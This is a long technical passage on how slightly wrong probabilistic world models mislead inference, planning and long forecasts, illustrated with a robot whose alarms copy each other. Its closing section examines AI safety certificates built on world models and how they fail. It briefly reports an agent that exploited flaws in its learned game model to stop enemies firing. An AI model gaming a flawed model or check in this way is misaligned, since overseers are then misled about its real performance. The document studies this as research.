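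This allows every sum the same leeway, although sums deep in a circuit often have less data behind them. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020) also use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which takes the amount of data into account. If N records reach a sum and n of them go to a particular input, that input's weight may lie between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

where s is usually a small number such as 1. Suppose the engineer applies this to all five of Q's numbers, using 100 records with exactly the expected frequencies. The answer after a double alarm then ranges from 0.86 to 0.91. With 10,000 records, the whole range is within 0.001 of 0.90, so like the Bayesian interval earlier, it closes in on the wrong value.

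Missing data can also determine the limits. In *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Levray and Belle (2019) let an incomplete record belong to several of the cases that a sum mixes. The lower limit on a case's weight counts only its complete records, and the upper limit also counts the incomplete ones.

Their best reported scores need careful interpretation because they choose the most favourable weights separately for each test record. On a dataset called Book, with values missing from 1% of the training records, this gives an average log-likelihood of −21.4, compared with −34.9 for average weights. An ordinary circuit trained on the complete data gets −36.7. But no single distribution could achieve the −21.4. For example, if a coin's probability of heads may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the same procedure gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each, which adds up to 1.2.

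### Two ranges that miss the truth

The range of 0.81 to 0.95 doesn't contain the true answer to the robot's question, 0.50. The probability of a person would have to fall to 0.012 to produce that answer, but it is 0.10 in the log. Changing that probability can't fix the error, because every circuit in the range still counts the copied alarm as new evidence.

The engineer could try a broader allowance and mix 5% of an arbitrary distribution into Q as a whole. The lowest answer comes from putting the entire 5% on "nobody there, both alarms":

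(0.95 × 0.081) / (0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05) = 0.57

Putting it on "person present, both alarms" gives the highest answer, 0.94. The truth is still outside. (Contaminating each list of weights and each sensor leaf by 5%, instead of the whole distribution, gives a narrower range of 0.78 to 0.94.)

With 6.7% instead of 5%, the range would just reach 0.50. But the engineer would have no basis in the model for choosing 6.7%, and even then the set of distributions would not contain P. Mixing cannot remove all of a state's probability, so the sensors would still sometimes disagree under every distribution in the set.

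The auditor can sometimes show that such a range is wrong without a camera. If the probability of a person is between 0.05 and 0.20, the probability of a double alarm computed from the circuit is between 0.05 and 0.17. The rate of double alarms in the log is 0.18, so with enough records she can tell that none of the permitted circuits is right.

She can then build a range that allows for the actual error. Suppose she trusts the tests of each sensor on its own but assumes nothing about how the two are related.

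1. With a person present, each sensor stays silent 10% of the time, so both fire between 80% and 90% of the time. The probability of "person, both alarms" is therefore between 0.08 and 0.09.
2. With nobody there, both fire at most 10% of the time. The probability of "nobody, both alarms" is between 0 and 0.09.
3. The probability of a person given a double alarm is then between 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47 and 1.

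This range is wide, but it contains the true answer. According to the log, double alarms have a probability of 0.18. This is possible only if both probabilities are at their maximum of 0.09, so the answer must be exactly 0.50. Dropping one doubtful assumption helped more here than loosening all the numbers a little.

### Guaranteed bounds for Bayesian networks

Engineers often know the probabilities in a Bayesian network only to within intervals. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) converts such a network into a credal circuit to get an upper limit on the probability of an event, such as a wrong decision.

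One number in the network may appear at several sums in the circuit. The method lets each copy vary separately, which makes the calculation fast but can make the limit too high. The paper's fictional example concerns how often a clinic might fail to treat a severe case of a disease. The clinic treats patients when their test result and symptoms agree (positive with symptoms, or negative without). At most 10% of patients have the severe strain. Half of those test positive, and the probability that they show symptoms is between 0.4 and 0.8.

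- Among severe cases with a positive test, the clinic misses those without symptoms, at most 60%.
- Among severe cases with a negative test, it misses those with symptoms, at most 80%.
- The limit is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

The 60% figure is based on a symptom probability of 0.4, and the 80% figure on 0.8. In this network the probability must be the same for both, so the clinic misses exactly half of severe cases whatever that probability is. The true maximum is therefore 0.05.

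On 768 benchmark queries for which Wijk and colleagues could compute the exact maximum, their limit was too high by 0.0018 on average. On another 192, the exact method ran out of memory, but their method still gave a guaranteed limit. Their method also handled a network with 70 variables combined with a decision rule in about five minutes.

They prove that the relaxed limit is exact for a network with extra links, in which each variable may depend on all earlier ones as long as its probability stays within the original interval. The limit therefore also covers structural errors, but only those that keep the probabilities within their intervals. In the clinic, 0.07 would be correct if symptoms could depend on the test result. In the robot's aisle, sensor B copies sensor A, so once the auditor knows A's reading, B fires with probability 0 or 1. An interval of 0.85 to 0.95 for B would not contain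 either value.

### Are unstable answers more often wrong?

A range that misses the truth can still be useful if wide ranges tend to accompany wrong answers. Mauá and colleagues tested this on 700 images of handwritten digits, half for training and half for testing. They measured each classification's robustness, the largest ε that leaves it unchanged.

| Measure | Median when right | Median when wrong |
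|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.0363 | 0.0029 |
| Gap between the two most probable digits | 0.0909 | 0.0880 |

Robustness separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the ordinary gap in probability did. No wrong answer had a robustness above 0.0199. But the circuit was right 99.3% of the time, so each test set of 350 images contained only two or three errors.

*Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* reports similar success in reading a digital display with faulty segments. The program classified a segment as meant to be on or off only if its whole probability range lay on one side of 0.5. For the segments it classified, the ordinary circuit was right nearly every time, even when up to 40% of the lit segments failed. The test was favourable because the researchers built the circuit from the same logical rules that generated the data, and only the weights were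 uncertain.

In a broader comparison, Villanueva Llerena and Mauá used circuits to fill in missing values. When the circuits were trained on full datasets, robustness identified reliable answers about as well as the gap in probability did. With only 1% of the training data, robustness was clearly better on two of three datasets. This makes sense because scarce data mainly make the weights unreliable.

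They also tested circuits that assign several labels to one item, with ε set so that about half the predictions counted as robust. Accuracy here means the overlap between predicted and true labels.

| Dataset | Robust predictions | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Health | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Arts | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Robust predictions were more accurate on seven of the nine datasets reported, but much less accurate on Arts and Scene. The gap in probability also failed on those two datasets, so the problem isn't specific to credal circuits.

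A robust answer can still be unreliable, as in the robot example. After a double alarm, Q's answer that someone is there stays the same under contamination of all its weights and sensor leaves up to an ε of about 0.15. This threshold is four times the median for correct digits, but the answer is right only half the time.

Instability can still be a good reason to check an answer against a second source. In *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) passed predictions with low robustness to another circuit, and accuracy generally rose across 46 datasets. Part of the gain may have come from the second circuit being better, particularly when the first was a naive Bayes classifier, but they also found gains when the first circuit wasn't restricted in this way. A robot could use a camera as the second source.

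### Retraining for the worst case

Instead of reporting a range, an engineer can use distributionally robust training to change the circuit so that it does less badly if the data differ from what it learned. This method chooses the model with the best worst-case score across all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution.

*PETER* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) does this to a finished circuit without using any training data. It measures the distance between two distributions by how far records must move, on average, to turn one into the other. For yes/no variables, the distance between two records is the number of values that differ.

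The method starts with two copies of the original circuit. The program adjusts the weights of one copy, the adversary, so that it produces records to which the other copy assigns low probability. A penalty keeps the adversary within the set distance of the original. The program then adjusts the other copy to assign the adversary's records higher probability, and repeats both steps.

Computing the true distance is generally infeasible, so the method uses a version that follows the circuit's structure and can be computed exactly. This version is never smaller than the true distance, so the adversary cannot choose some distributions whose true distance is within the set limit. The method therefore protects against fewer distributions than the limit suggests.

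Ciotinga and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. The table gives average log-likelihoods for NLTCS, which has 16 yes/no variables. An adversarial flip is the change to one value that lowers the plain circuit's score the most.

| Test records | Plain circuit | Retrained circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −6.09 | −6.79 |
| One adversarial flip | −11.26 | −9.31 |
| One random flip | −8.41 | −8.04 |

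Retraining raises the score by 1.95 per record with one adversarial flip and lowers it by 0.70 per clean record, so a typical clean record gets about half its former probability. Retraining therefore raises the average score only if more than about 26% of records contain an adversarial flip. For random flips, the threshold is about 65%.

Protecting against five flips lowers the score on clean records further, to −9.90, but raises the score under attack from −23.02 to −11.75. A model of sixteen fair coin tosses would score −11.09 on any record, so the retrained circuit still does slightly worse under this attack than a model that has learned nothing. A worse attack on the retrained circuit is possible, because the researchers chose these flips to lower the plain circuit's score.

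The drop in clean score from retraining varies by dataset. On Netflix, retraining for one flip lowered the score only from −57.59 to −57.66, but the plain circuit still did slightly better on randomly altered records.

Retraining changes the weights but not the structure, so it wouldn't link the robot's sensors. If it lowered the sensors' reliability in Q by changing each one's 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the answer after a double alarm would improve from 0.90 to 0.64, but the answer after A alone would fall from the correct 0.50 to 0.31.

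### Correcting an average with checked cases

To correct an answer whatever the source of the error, the auditor needs facts from outside the model. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's predictions on many unchecked cases with a small random sample of checked ones:

corrected average = average prediction on unchecked cases + average of (outcome − prediction) on checked cases

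The second term estimates the model's average error. If there are N unchecked and n checked cases, the 95% interval is approximately

± 1.96 × √(variance of predictions / N + variance of (outcome − prediction) / n)

Suppose the auditor checks 200 double alarms and finds a person in 100. Q predicts 0.90 every time, so its average error is 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40, and the corrected answer is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The predictions don't vary, so only the second variance, 0.25, contributes to the interval, which is ±1.96 × √(0.25 / 200), or about ±0.07.

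The result did not depend on the model. Dividing 100 by 200 would have given her the same answer with the same interval, even if Q had predicted 0.20. Whenever a query has fixed evidence and the model gives one answer to it, a sample alone works just as well.

The model can help when its predictions vary from case to case and partly follow the outcomes. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often someone is in the aisle overall. She has 200 randomly chosen records with camera checks and 100,000 with alarm readings only. Q's predictions average 0.163 because Q is very overconfident after double alarms, and the checked records would typically correct this to about 0.10. The next table compares the intervals, assuming the checked records occur in the proportions P predicts.

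| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Checked records alone | ±0.042 |
| Corrected average, using Q | ±0.039 |
| Corrected average, using the circuit with five copied alarms | ±0.042 |
| Corrected average, with either circuit's predictions rescaled | ±0.032 |

With five copied alarms, the circuit's predictions are so overconfident that the correction gives a very slightly wider interval than ignoring the circuit. A later version of the method fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the data. The 200 checked records then give an interval about as narrow as 330 would without the circuit.

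Estimating that factor adds error when the sample is small. Pranav Mani and colleagues showed in 2025 that the rescaled method can do worse than the checked sample alone if predictions and outcomes are only weakly correlated. For normally distributed data, it does better only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. That threshold is 0.07 for 200 cases and 0.24 for 20. Q's predictions have a correlation of about 0.62 with the presence of a person, which is above both thresholds.

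People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem, since human grades are expensive and a model can grade thousands of answers cheaply. In a 2025 paper, Pierre Boyeau and colleagues combined the two kinds of grades in this way and increased the effective number of human grades by up to 50% in experiments with GPT-4. In another 2025 paper, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues used a language model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. This reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% on each of three tasks: politeness, stance and bias.

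These gains are useful but modest, and they depend on choosing the checked cases at random, or with known probabilities, from the population in question. If all 200 came from day shifts, the formula would correct the night-time predictions by the daytime error.

### Sets of possible outcomes

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which uses checked cases to give each new case a set of outcomes rather than to correct an average. The set should contain the true outcome at least, say, 95% of the time. The method relies on the same ranking of held-out records as the conformal p-values used earlier to detect unfamiliar inputs.

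1. Score each checked case by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
2. Sort the scores. With 1,000 checked cases and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 951st smallest.
3. For a new case, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

This works because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. So it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 951, even if the model is badly wrong.

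In the aisle, if 1,000 checked records matched the proportions P predicts, 810 would score 0.0014 (nobody there, no alarms), 90 would score 0.10 (person, both alarms), 90 would score 0.90 (nobody, both alarms) and 10 would score 0.9986 (person, no alarms). The 951st smallest score is 0.90, so the set is "person or nobody" after both alarms and "nobody" after no alarms. The first set is a fair description of a 50% chance, though it doesn't give the probability itself.

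The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the checked cases and the new one are equally likely in any order. Independent records from the same source meet this condition. If the detector later fails, both sensors stay silent, every set contains only "nobody", and 10% of the sets are wrong instead of at most 5%.

Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. With a target of 85%, the threshold falls to 0.10, and the set after a double alarm contains only "person". The sets are still right 90% of the time overall, but only half the time after a double alarm.

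When a person is present, even the 95% sets leave out "person" 10% of the time, because the sensors miss them. The auditor could demand 95% coverage in these cases by setting a separate threshold from the 100 checked records with a person present. The 96th smallest score in those records is 0.9986, so every set would then include "person", even when the sensors are silent. If the robot may move only when "person" is not in the set, it would never move. Both sensors read a detector that misses one person in ten, and changing the threshold cannot make it catch more people.

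## Planning and long forecasts with a slightly wrong model

The robot's questions so far were about a single moment. To plan a route, it also has to forecast many steps ahead and choose between actions. A model that is nearly right about the next step can be badly wrong about the fiftieth. Choosing actions adds to the problem because a planner tends to pick those whose value the model overestimates, and because the robot's new behaviour can take it into situations that are rare in the log.

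### One per cent per step

Suppose that, from any state, the model's distribution for the next state is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the world's. We can see how much error can build up by imagining the model and the world running side by side.

1. Start both in the same state. Since the two distributions differ by at most 0.01, one can draw the two next states jointly so that they match with probability at least 0.99.
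2. While they match, the same is true of the following step. The two runs therefore still match after t steps with probability at least 0.99ᵗ.
3. An event can differ in probability between the two runs only through the cases in which they have separated, so the distance after t steps is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ.

After 50 steps the limit is 0.39, and some errors reach it. Suppose one metre of floor in a hundred has an oil patch that stops the robot, and the model contains no oil. The model gives a 50-metre trip a 100% chance of success, but the true chance is 61%.

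Other errors level off as the forecast gets longer. Say a person enters an empty aisle with probability 0.02 each minute and leaves an occupied one with probability 0.18, so that someone is there 10% of the time. If the model has 0.03 in place of 0.02, its long-range forecast settles at 14%. But the error does build up if the robot needs the probability that anyone will enter an empty aisle in the next 50 minutes. The model gives 0.78 when the correct probability is 0.64.

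A limit on KL divergence is especially useful for long forecasts. The divergence adds up from step to step, so the bound that Pinsker's inequality gives on total variation distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. With a limit of 0.0002 per step, the bound is 0.01 after one step and 0.07 after 50.

In reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma turns one-step errors into a limit on the error in a policy's value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. For a one-step distance of δ, the lemma limits the error in value to

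γδ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.98 and δ = 0.01, this is 24.5 out of a possible 50. Doubling the horizon to 100 raises it to 99 out of a possible 100. Errors in the rewards do less harm, because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon (*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

The original lemma overcounts. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces this to an assumption that the model can misplace a new share of probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. The side-by-side argument avoids this mistake and lowers the limit from 24.5 to 16.4. But *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis cannot remove the dependence on the horizon, and that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model.

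The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) is more useful to an auditor, because it averages the one-step error over the states the policy visits in the model. She can run the policy in the model, list those states, and collect real records from them.

She can also find out what kind of error the model makes. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error at each step into response error, where it predicts the wrong reward from the right state, and state-displacement error, where it has drifted into the wrong state. If she restarts the model from the recorded state at every step, only the response error is left.

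### The demon's apprentice

Total variation distance is a strict measure. By a looser measure, a model can look almost perfect and still produce terrible forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue this with a story in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. A demon who knows everything about the world has two apprentices with the same unlimited computing power as his. Neither apprentice can observe the starting state exactly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations, but the Freshman's equation is slightly wrong. The Freshman is in much the same position as someone with an exact circuit and a misspecified model.

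They forecast the density of fish in a pond, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Freshman's equation is

density next week = 4 × density × (1 − density)

The true equation has a small extra term that never changes the result of a single step by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities consistent with the true one and ran them through both the true equation and the Freshman's. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts overlapped fairly well. After eight they no longer overlapped at all, and the Freshman was giving high probability to densities that did not occur. In 2,048 repetitions from random starting points, the eight-week forecasts agreed only about a quarter of the time.

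A rough calculation explains the eight weeks. The Freshman's equation doubles a small difference each week on average, and 0.005 doubled seven times is 0.64. The Senior's cloud spreads just as fast, but it still covers the true density. The 50-step limit above gives the Freshman no guarantee, because both equations are deterministic. From an exact starting density, each puts all its probability on a single point. The two points nearly always differ, so the one-step total variation distance is 1 even when they are close together.

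The four-week forecasts were dangerous too. In the story, the Freshman opens a casino and sets his payouts at one divided by his forecast probability. Nine gamblers, who know no more than he does, each bet a tenth of their money on events whose quoted probabilities fall within some range. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave 2,048 such casinos a million pounds each, most went bust within a few rounds and none lasted past about 40 rounds.

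The casino's losses came from small probabilities that were wrong by a large factor. If the Freshman quotes 1/256 for an event that happens one time in 20, he pays out £12.80 on average for every pound staked. The casino became sustainable once he refused to quote any probability below 0.2. His quotes for an event and its opposite could then total more than 1, so they were no longer probabilities. Frigg and colleagues suggest that the minimum he needs measures how inadequate his model is.

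### How much the pond proves

Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to a model's structure the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect of chaos theory. With climate projections in mind, they think forecasters should assume that nonlinear models suffer from it unless someone shows otherwise. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that this is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, picks out two of the critics' objections. The first is that there is no general way to say how close two equations are. The second is that the relevant mathematics shows only that small errors can grow.

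Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg make the first point in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), arguing that a small one-step error is too weak a test of closeness. If you round the Freshman's result to two decimal places every week, the one-step error is again at most 0.005. But only 101 densities are then possible, so every forecast eventually repeats in a cycle, quite unlike the original behaviour.

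This is a good objection to one-step error as a general standard. But the pond example also meets a stricter test of closeness, because the slopes of its two equations differ by at most 0.08 on a scale from −4 to 4.

The general conclusion has weaker support. Frigg and colleagues rely on theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equation leave the overall pattern of its trajectories intact. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Nabergall and colleagues point out that these theorems don't cover the pond's own equation. The theorems for step-by-step systems require every state to have a single predecessor, but in the pond, densities of 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64. Frigg and colleagues concede that they know of no rigorous proof that probability forecasts from unstable systems drift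 apart in general.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that Smale's result leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models. He thinks stability matters, but says that requiring forecasters to prove it "seems hopeless". He also finds that both sides accept structural error as a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many. The argument continues, with Frigg and Smith (2022) maintaining in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that the criticisms fail.

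Dethier thinks both camps pay too much attention to chaos. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow appreciably, so astronomers can still predict where Mercury will be next century. He would ask whether a conclusion survives changes to the assumptions that the evidence leaves open, and the robot's 0.90 does not.

The pond example shows that a small one-step error doesn't justify trusting a long forecast. That is enough for an auditor, though the critics seem right that one pond can't show how common the problem is. An auditor should score forecasts at the lead time the plan uses, since a check at four weeks would have given little warning of the failure at eight. Longer lead times aren't always worse. By weeks 16 and 32 the two clouds looked similar again, because both had spread into the pond's long-run pattern.

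The Freshman could also have added random noise of about 0.005 to each step. The noise and the error would both have doubled every week, so his cloud would probably still have covered the true density. But his forecast would have been vaguer.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

The robot now compares 100 actions that are all worth exactly zero, using estimates that have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the robot picks the highest, which will be about 2.5 on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three actions and about 4.9 with a million. It shrinks as the true values move apart, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the numbers in one figure did not change that pattern.

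Exact inference helps a little here because it adds no errors of its own. If a solver added independent errors as large as the model's, the disappointment would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. But fast exact queries also let a planner compare far more plans, which increases the disappointment.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the right correction halves every estimate. The estimate for the best-looking of 100 options then drops from 3.5 to about 1.8, which is what that option is worth on average. The correction requires knowing how large the model's errors are, and it assumes that they are random.

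Systematic errors can also affect which option the robot chooses. Suppose it can cross either of two aisles, and all the alarms in both are silent. The first aisle has the five copied alarms from earlier, so the circuit puts the chance of a person at one in 531,442 when it is really one in 82. The second has a single, more accurate alarm, which misses 1% of people and gives false alarms 1% of the time. The circuit correctly puts the chance of a person there at one in 892. The robot takes the first aisle because the circuit's large error makes it look safer, although it is about eleven times as dangerous.

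In a well-known 2018 experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, and the temperature sets how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
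| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters hardly ever fired, so the agent learned nothing about dodging and did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. In some early runs, the agent also found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all, but these worked only in the model. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made such flaws harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from.

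There is a limit to the damage if the model's error in value is at most G for every available plan. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* proves it in three steps:

1. The truly best plan is worth at most G more than the model's estimate of it.
2. The model rates the chosen plan at least as highly as the truly best one.
3. The chosen plan is worth at most G less than the model's estimate of it.

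The robot therefore loses at most 2G by trusting the model. In the 50-step example, 2G is about 33 out of 50, so the guarantee is weak. G has to bound the model's error on every plan in the set, because the planner may choose the plan with the largest error.

An auditor can remove the random part of the curse by re-estimating the chosen plan's value from fresh data. In the example with 100 worthless actions, the second estimate would average zero. But refitting the same circuit to fresh data would not reveal the copied alarms, so some of the new evidence has to come from trying the plan.

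### Plans that leave the log

A held-out score measures the model's error on the situations in the log, and a plan can change how often those situations occur. Suppose the log comes from human drivers who entered an aisle during a double alarm in 1% of the steps. The model's average one-step error over the log is 0.001, which would allow an error of up to about 0.05 over 50 steps. But all of the one-step error could come from that one action, in which case the model's error each time a driver took it would be 0.1. If the robot's plan takes the action at every step, the upper limit on the error over 50 steps becomes 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.995.

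This is the earlier problem of rare evidence, but here the planner makes the rare case common. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second form of the simulation lemma that covers this problem by adding a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. The auditor can estimate this difference by counting how often the log contains the plan's actions in the states where the plan would take them. If the count is near zero, the forecast comes from the model's assumptions. Even a high count doesn't settle whether acting would produce the results observed in the log, since the drivers may have entered for reasons that the log doesn't record.

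The model with the best one-step accuracy isn't necessarily the best one to plan with either, as Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) and Joseph and colleagues (2013) both pointed out.

### When looking less far ahead works better

If errors build up with distance, a planner might do better by ignoring the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that this can be true even when the distant future matters. They considered planners that estimate a model from data, treat it as correct, and plan with a discount factor smaller than the true one, which shortens their horizon. They judged the resulting policies by the true discount factor.

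Planning over a shorter horizon can improve results when the model is estimated, though never when it is exact. Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting. A planner that considers only the immediate reward has the same best policy whatever the estimated model predicts about later states. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be optimal under some estimate, so chance errors are more likely to make the planner choose a poor one. More data reduces these errors, so the best horizon gets longer as data accumulates.

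A small example shows both effects. The robot picks one of ten aisles. The first yields one delivery now and none later. The other nine yield half a delivery now on average, and one of them leads to one more delivery later. The robot knows the immediate yields, but its estimates of later deliveries in those nine aisles have random errors.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Looks only at the present | Looks ahead |
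|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 delivery | 0.87 |
| 0.2 (about 25 times as much data) | 1.00 delivery | 1.50 |

The far-sighted robot picks one of the eight worthless aisles 63% of the time when its estimates are poor, but nearly always finds the best aisle when they are good.

The loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features that limit this loss when the model is accurate. Some involve the rewards alone, and others involve how states follow one another. An engineer without such a guarantee can choose the horizon by testing several on real trials. The value the model predicts is an unreliable basis for the choice because the planner has inflated it.

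### Exact queries over logged behaviour

Even when the model is slightly wrong, approximate calculation is not a better way to plan. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (2023) argues that solver error is itself a serious obstacle in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed log without trying actions itself. A common approach fits a sequence model to the log and then queries it for actions that lead to high returns. The paper's method, Trifle, uses a probabilistic circuit to compute the answers exactly instead of estimating them from a few samples. On nine standard tasks with simulated walking and running robots, Trifle achieved more of the top scores than any competing method, and its advantage was clear in environments with a lot of randomness.

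When outcomes are random, the wording of the planner's query matters. Suppose one action returns 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 5. If the query is which action goes with a return of 10, the exact answer is the first, even though it returns only 1 on average. The planner should instead compute each action's average return by summing over all possible outcomes. A circuit can do this sum exactly, whereas an estimate from a few sampled futures may be too high because they happen to include a win.

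Trifle's results don't conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues. Its scores come from running the policies in the test environments, so they are evidence that removing solver error can improve decisions. But Trifle draws its candidate actions from a model of the logged behaviour, which keeps its plans close to situations the data cover. A planner that searched freely for the highest value in the same circuit would get equally exact answers about states that hardly appear in the log, and the benchmark scores don't measure how good those answers would be.

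## Safety guarantees that rest on a world model

A planner that relies on a faulty model usually wastes effort or money, but a safety certificate based on the same model may lead people to deploy a dangerous machine. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed certifying powerful AI systems by proving claims about a model of the world. An auditor must judge how well that model matches the world, because the proof can't establish this.

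### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, relative to the world model.

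They argue that testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems. A driverless car that travels a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. They argue that theory can do better, and give bridges as an example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade.

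Suppose the robot's specification allows it to find a person in at most one of every 500 aisles it enters, and the robot enters only when both alarms are silent. Under Q, the probability of a person after silence is 1 in 730, so a verifier would correctly prove that the robot complies. The actual probability is 1 in 82, about six times the permitted rate.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily this can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. They suggest applying this rule to a car's cameras, radar and laser sensors. Each of the robot's alarms misses 10% of people, so the rule would give a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 10% because alarm B copies alarm A.

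### A limit on harm from many theories

An engineer who doesn't trust any single model can keep a list of theories and plan for the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem.

1. Give every theory on the list a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and a cutoff α smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.
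3. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
4. For a proposed action, compute the probability of harm under each theory kept, and take the highest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds that number, for any action at any time, even if the data are not independent. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior. This product exceeds α, so the true theory stays among those kept.

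A simpler version for independent data from a fixed source multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

In the robot example, suppose the list contains Q, with a prior of 0.9, and the true theory that B copies A, with a prior of 0.1. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so we set it to 0.004. Harm means the robot enters and someone is there.

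| Alarms | Harm under Q | Harm under the true theory | Limit at first | Limit after about 35 typical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both silent | 1 in 730 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 82 |

The limit is valid from the start. After a double alarm, it is too cautious until the alarm readings, which always agree, push Q below the cutoff.

A test by Bengio and colleagues showed how restrictive this caution can be. An agent chose among ten options on a device up to 25 times, and the rewards depended on ten hidden yes/no values. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the device exploded and the episode ended. All 1,024 possible theories had equal priors, and the true one was always on the list. A 95% guarantee therefore required α to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to zero. It rejected few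 when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At large values of α, it also usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

The risk allowed per action also adds up over a long plan. Even with a safeguard that used the true theory, there were many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

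In a realistic setting the cutoff would be far smaller. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The procedure would then have to keep almost every theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted, including very pessimistic ones. Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, so the engineer has to guess how small α should be.

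### If the true theory is not on the list

The theorem assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero. Suppose the engineer never thought of copied alarms. Her list contains Q and a circuit that ignores sensor B, each with a prior of 0.5. Both are false, but the second happens to give the right answer to both of the robot's questions. It fits the alarm readings worse than Q does, so after about 22 typical records it falls below the cutoff of 0.004. The limit after silence then changes from a correct 1 in 82 to a wrong 1 in 730, and further data make the engineer more confident in the wrong limit.

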